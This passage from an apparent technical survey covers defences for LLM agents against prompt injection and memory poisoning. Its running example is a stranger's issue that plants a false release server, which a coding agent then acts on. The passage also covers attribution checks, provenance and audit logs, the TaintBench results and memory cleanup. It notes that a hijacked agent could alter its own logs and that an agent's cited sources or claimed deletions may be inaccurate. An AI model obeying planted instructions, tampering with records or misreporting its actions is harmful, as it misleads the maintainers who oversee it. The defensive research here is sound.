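The evidence about CausalArmor is less direct because its code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed its score from the published description. With the same agent and scoring model, 3.4% of attacks succeeded against their version, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% in the original tests. Their live test of AttriGuard also used one fixed instruction, so it doesn't show how either the attack or the defence would fare against someone who adapts.

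Agents legitimately depend on outside information, and the three methods allow for this in different ways. Kim and colleagues rely on the rewriting step to keep facts such as an account number, so a false alarm mainly causes delay. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the defence, which added about 2.4 seconds each time. Kim and colleagues also advise against using CausalArmor alone and recommend asking the user to confirm high-risk actions.

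He and colleagues distinguish between partial and complete delegation. Delegation is partial if a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should still stop an email to Carol. Delegation is complete if the user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list. An attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item. He and colleagues treat such cases as outside AttriGuard's scope and removed them from AgentDojo, along with attacks that involve no tool call, 62 of 944 attacks in total. They point out that attribution cannot establish whether the content the user chose to rely on is genuine.

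AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, has a similar limit. It can detect that an action depends on a planted instruction, but it can't determine whether a plausible recipient address is the right one.

*ActGuard* (September 2026) describes a method that handles these two problems separately. If the agent proposes using an unexpected tool, the method hides parts of the history one at a time to find what led to that choice. If the tool is expected, the method traces values such as recipients and web addresses to the tool results they came from. For the transfer to Alice, this would correctly identify the bank lookup as the source of the account number. Someone would still have to specify that account numbers may come from a bank lookup but not from an incoming email.

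The same is true of the deployment edit, since attribution would point just as strongly to a migration guide the maintainer chose to follow as to the stranger's issue.

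## Tracing an action back after it has happened

Suppose a release from the project in the running example goes to a server that nobody on the team recognises. The deployment edit has already taken effect, so no check can stop it. The maintainer has to find out why the agent made the edit and what else the same cause has affected.

Three kinds of evidence may be available. A *log* lists what happened in order: the agent read an issue, ran a build and edited a file. A *provenance record* links each item to what it came from. For example, it might link the new server name to a sentence in the issue. The model may have given an *explanation*, in answer to a question or in the reasoning it wrote while working.

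### Which evidence to rely on

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on this subject in June. They distinguish provenance links by how each link came to exist:

- *Instrumented* links come from the harness. Since the harness runs the tools, it can record which call produced which result.
- *Inferred* links are worked out afterwards by a person or a program, for instance by running the agent again without one source.
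- *Declared* links come from the agent itself, as when it cites a document.

An investigator can trust instrumented links as much as the log that records them. Inferred links are estimates. Declared links only suggest where to look, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions. Its written reasoning has the same weakness, because the model produced that too.

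An ordinary log of tool calls already contains most of what the harness can observe, and even a record of every token would not show whether the agent would have acted differently without the issue. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend making runs replayable rather than logging more detail.

### What a useful record contains

| Item | In the running example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
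| Source, author and version | The issue, the account that filed it, and the time the agent read it | The reporter may edit or delete the issue later |
| Content read | The exact text the harness gave the model | The page may hide comments that the model received |
| Derived values | The server name `server-2` and the agent's summary of the issue | Reworded text no longer matches its source |
| Tool arguments, each with its sources | The file's path and the new release target | One call can mix legitimate and planted values |
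| Reviewer's decision and evidence | Who approved the edit and what they saw | The reviewer may have missed the change or never seen it |
| Committed effect | The new version of the file and the release service's receipt | The agent may have proposed something different |

*AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that keeps several of these items. The defence registers sources, records the grounds for each decision and lists effects in a ledger, so an investigator can rebuild the graph later.

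With such a record, the maintainer can work backwards from the release:

1. The release service's receipt identifies the version of the deployment file it used.
2. The commit record shows that this version came from the agent's session, and that a maintainer approved it along with the build repair.
3. The tool call shows that the agent changed the release target to `server-2`.
4. That name is not in the maintainer's request, the build log or the source files, but it is in the issue.
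5. The saved copy of the issue contains a request to use that server, from an account with no role in the project.

Step 4 is the weakest because it shows only that the issue contained the value, not that the issue caused the edit. The maintainer can test the link by re-running that step without the issue, as the systems in the previous section do before commit. Because there is no hurry now, they can repeat the test many times if the record includes the full context and the same model is still available.

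### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

A hijacked agent with a shell could alter a log stored in its own workspace. GitHub therefore takes most of its records for Agentic Workflows at the boundaries around the agent:

| Where | What the system records |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Network activity and its destinations |
| Proxy to the model provider | Authenticated requests, and metadata about the model's requests and responses |
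| Tool gateway and tool servers | Tool calls |
| Inside the agent's container | Potentially sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |

The agent cannot simply edit records made outside its container, but records made inside it are more exposed to tampering. Together, the logs should show what the agent contacted and which tools it called, but not how the issue led to the edit. If the proxy keeps only metadata, an investigator also has to look elsewhere for the text the model read.

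Keeping the log separate from the agent doesn't prevent the people who operate both from tampering with the log. Wang and colleagues compared observability and provenance systems and found no mention of signed or tamper-evident traces in the systems' descriptions. An outside auditor needs such traces, though a team debugging its own agent may not.

### Draft standards for audit records

Several people have proposed record formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party keep its own record. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and outside services record what they carried out. Shared identifiers connect the records. If the agent's record of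 the deployment were false, the release service's record could contradict it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the audit store logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own records can't prove to an outsider what it did. They also allow each agent to run its own store, which requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), each record includes a digest of the one before, so altering an old record breaks the chain. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, and signatures are optional in this format. In AGTP-LOG, another draft on the IETF (2026) site, the platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key the agent cannot access. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format for agent conversations.

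All four are still working drafts. The EU's AI Act creates some legal pressure to agree on a standard because, as Sharif points out, it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

Older standards cover parts of the problem. PROV-DM, from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for recording what produced what, and OpenTelemetry describes the steps of a computation spread across several programs. Wang and colleagues found few schemas that combine these steps with memory, evidence and changes to outside systems. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain or scores whether a provenance record helps to repair damage. Their survey was not exhaustive, so other work may fill some of these gaps. A signature protects a record from alteration, but the record can still contain a link that was inferred wrongly.

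### How NeuroTaint follows text through an agent

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduced in April, tries to supply the links that an ordinary log lacks. Its user lists the tools that return outside text and the tools that can cause serious effects. As the agent works, NeuroTaint adds these calls and the agent's memory operations to a graph. For each serious call, the audit then looks for signs that a connected source reached it:

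1. **Copying with a marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to a tool result when the agent reads it. If the code appears in the later call, the agent copied that text.
2. **Partial copying.** NeuroTaint finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the source *s* and an argument *a*. It reports a match if |LCS(*s*, *a*)| / min(|*s*|, |*a*|) is at least 0.15.
3. **Rewording.** A small model converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning. NeuroTaint ordinarily reports a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.60.
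4. **A short passage in a long source.** NeuroTaint repeats the comparison on pieces of the source, since a planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a whole web page.
5. **Influence without copying.** If nothing matches, a model reads the history with the source replaced by neutral text and judges whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last test covers cases such as a repeated release, where the call might contain no text from the issue that prompted it. But this test is weaker than re-running the agent, because it relies on one model's prediction of what another would do.

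These methods suit an audit better than a live check, because a false match in an audit takes up some of an investigator's time, while one in a live check could block legitimate work. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, none of it while the agent was working. However, NeuroTaint reports the deployment edit only after it has happened.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text reaches or influences a serious action. In the other half, the agent uses tools that bring in outside text and tools that take serious actions, but the text doesn't reach or influence those actions. They used TaintBench to compare NeuroTaint with FIDES, the label-based system described earlier, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. They ran each scenario five times and took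 the majority result.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Text passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other scenarios with no flow | 186 | 2 | 97 |

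NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. FIDES found 54.0% of the flows, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES.

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage in several ways. FIDES enforces a policy before an action, so caution is reasonable whenever untrusted text *could* have influenced it, but TaintBench counts that caution as an error. FIDES also raised no alarm in the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a problem with the setup. The two systems scored almost the same on two existing test sets, which label unsafe actions rather than flows.

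NeuroTaint's low number of false alarms may also be partly due to knowing in advance which scenarios had no flow. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies", which may apply to those scenarios. Even so, NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action only resembled the source in topic. This matters for the running example because a legitimate repair will usually be about the same thing as the bug report that led to it. *AGATE* reports similar difficulties with rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content.

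A second reviewer can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of NeuroTaint's 203 alarms justified blocking the action, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight that had flagged real flows.

### Read on Monday, acted on on Friday

Suppose the agent reads the stranger's issue on Monday while sorting bug reports, and saves the note "Releases go to `server-2`" in its memory. On Friday, the maintainer asks it to prepare a release. The agent finds the note and changes the deployment file to match.

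Friday's log contains a genuine request and a note in the agent's own words, but no issue. A trace of that session alone ends at the note, which a reviewer may mistake for an established fact about the project.

To connect the two days, NeuroTaint saves the issue's label with the note and saves its graph when Monday's session ends. On Friday it reloads the graph, and it recovers the label when the agent retrieves the note. Retrieval doesn't raise an alarm, since the agent may ignore the note. When the agent makes the deployment edit, NeuroTaint tests whether the note's contents reached that edit.

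An agent can also distort an instruction when saving it to memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the details without the date, then pays an obsolete account on 13 July. A record that keeps only the stored note would not show that the original document included an expiry date.

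They tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. The later tasks contained cues likely to bring up the planted content, so these rates don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

Bad content also spreads within an agent's memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool result and followed it through many later sessions with five memory systems. An agent that acts on a bad note may save an account of what it did, which creates another bad note. With ordinary attack text and GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, between 18% and 40% of the later retrievals of bad content included notes created this way, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original note would have left these later notes in memory.

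### Finding and removing what came from the issue

Once the maintainer has traced the deployment edit back to the issue, they need to search forwards from the issue for everything else it influenced:

| What the search may find | What the maintainer can do |
|---|---|
| Monday's note, its summaries and later copies | Delete or correct them |
| Staged edits and unsent messages | Discard them |
| The committed deployment file | Restore the old release target, keeping any later legitimate edits |
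| Approvals based on the issue's claims | Revoke them and review the changes again |
| Secrets the agent read or sent | Replace them |
| Published comments and releases | Correct or withdraw them |

Clearing the agent's conversation does none of this. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that the changes the agent has already made to its environment remain.

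Searching by source works much better than searching for suspicious wording. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean up a poisoned memory. Deleting entries from untrusted sources had the best recovery score, 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. The detectors look for signs of an attack, and a false statement about the right server has none. The same team created the memory format and the test, so the result is not independent.

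However, a source label can't separate true claims from false ones within a single entry. If the agent had saved "The parser fails on empty files, and releases go to `server-2`", deleting the note would also remove the useful fact about the parser. In the same test, no automatic method could remove such instructions without also removing the legitimate content around them. *memorywire* sets these entries aside for a person to review.

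Agents often do this kind of repair badly. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their memory without telling them which entry was bad. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the required good memories in only 56.1%. With the A-MEM memory system, the success rate ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the harness and the model.

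Chen and colleagues judged success by comparing the stored memories before and after, rather than accepting an agent's claim that it had deleted something. A failed search does not prove deletion either. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system still held the exact planted text, although the query did not return it. For this reason, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating reduced retrieval as evidence of forgetting.

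Knowing which entry is bad makes it much easier to restore an agent's normal responses. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted the known bad entry from the store, then ran retrieval and the agent again. In the cases it analysed, over 90% of responses returned to normal at each of three difficulty levels.

Another option is to restore everything to a point before the agent read the issue. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tested this in ten trials of one attack. In every trial, a model identified the step that brought in the planted text, and the system restored the checkpoint before it, typically in 1.8 seconds. The system also closed the old history so that the agent could not resume from it. But these sessions had only five steps, and going back from Friday to Monday would also discard a week of legitimate work.

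Replaying the later work can save some of it. *PropGuard* (2026), which deals with groups of agents, corrects the contaminated source, then has the affected agents redo the steps that depended on it, in their original order. In the running example, the agent would prepare Friday's release again without the false note. The replay would have to run in a staging area, or it might publish the release a second time.

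### Where undoing stops

The maintainer can restore a local file, but can only compensate for a release that people have installed, by publishing a correct version and asking them to upgrade.

The maintainer may also lack some of the records needed for the search. If another company's agent received the false server name, the maintainer depends on that company's records to find out what the agent did next. If the search follows every possible influence, it may return everything the maintainer's agent has written since Monday. A practical order is to remove exact copies first, then re-run uncertain steps without the issue, and have a person decide the remaining cases.

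A trace can also stop at a person. Suppose a maintainer read the issue, believed its claim about the server, and later asked the agent to change the release target. The record would correctly list the maintainer's request as the source of the edit, but it would not link that request to the stranger whose issue prompted it.
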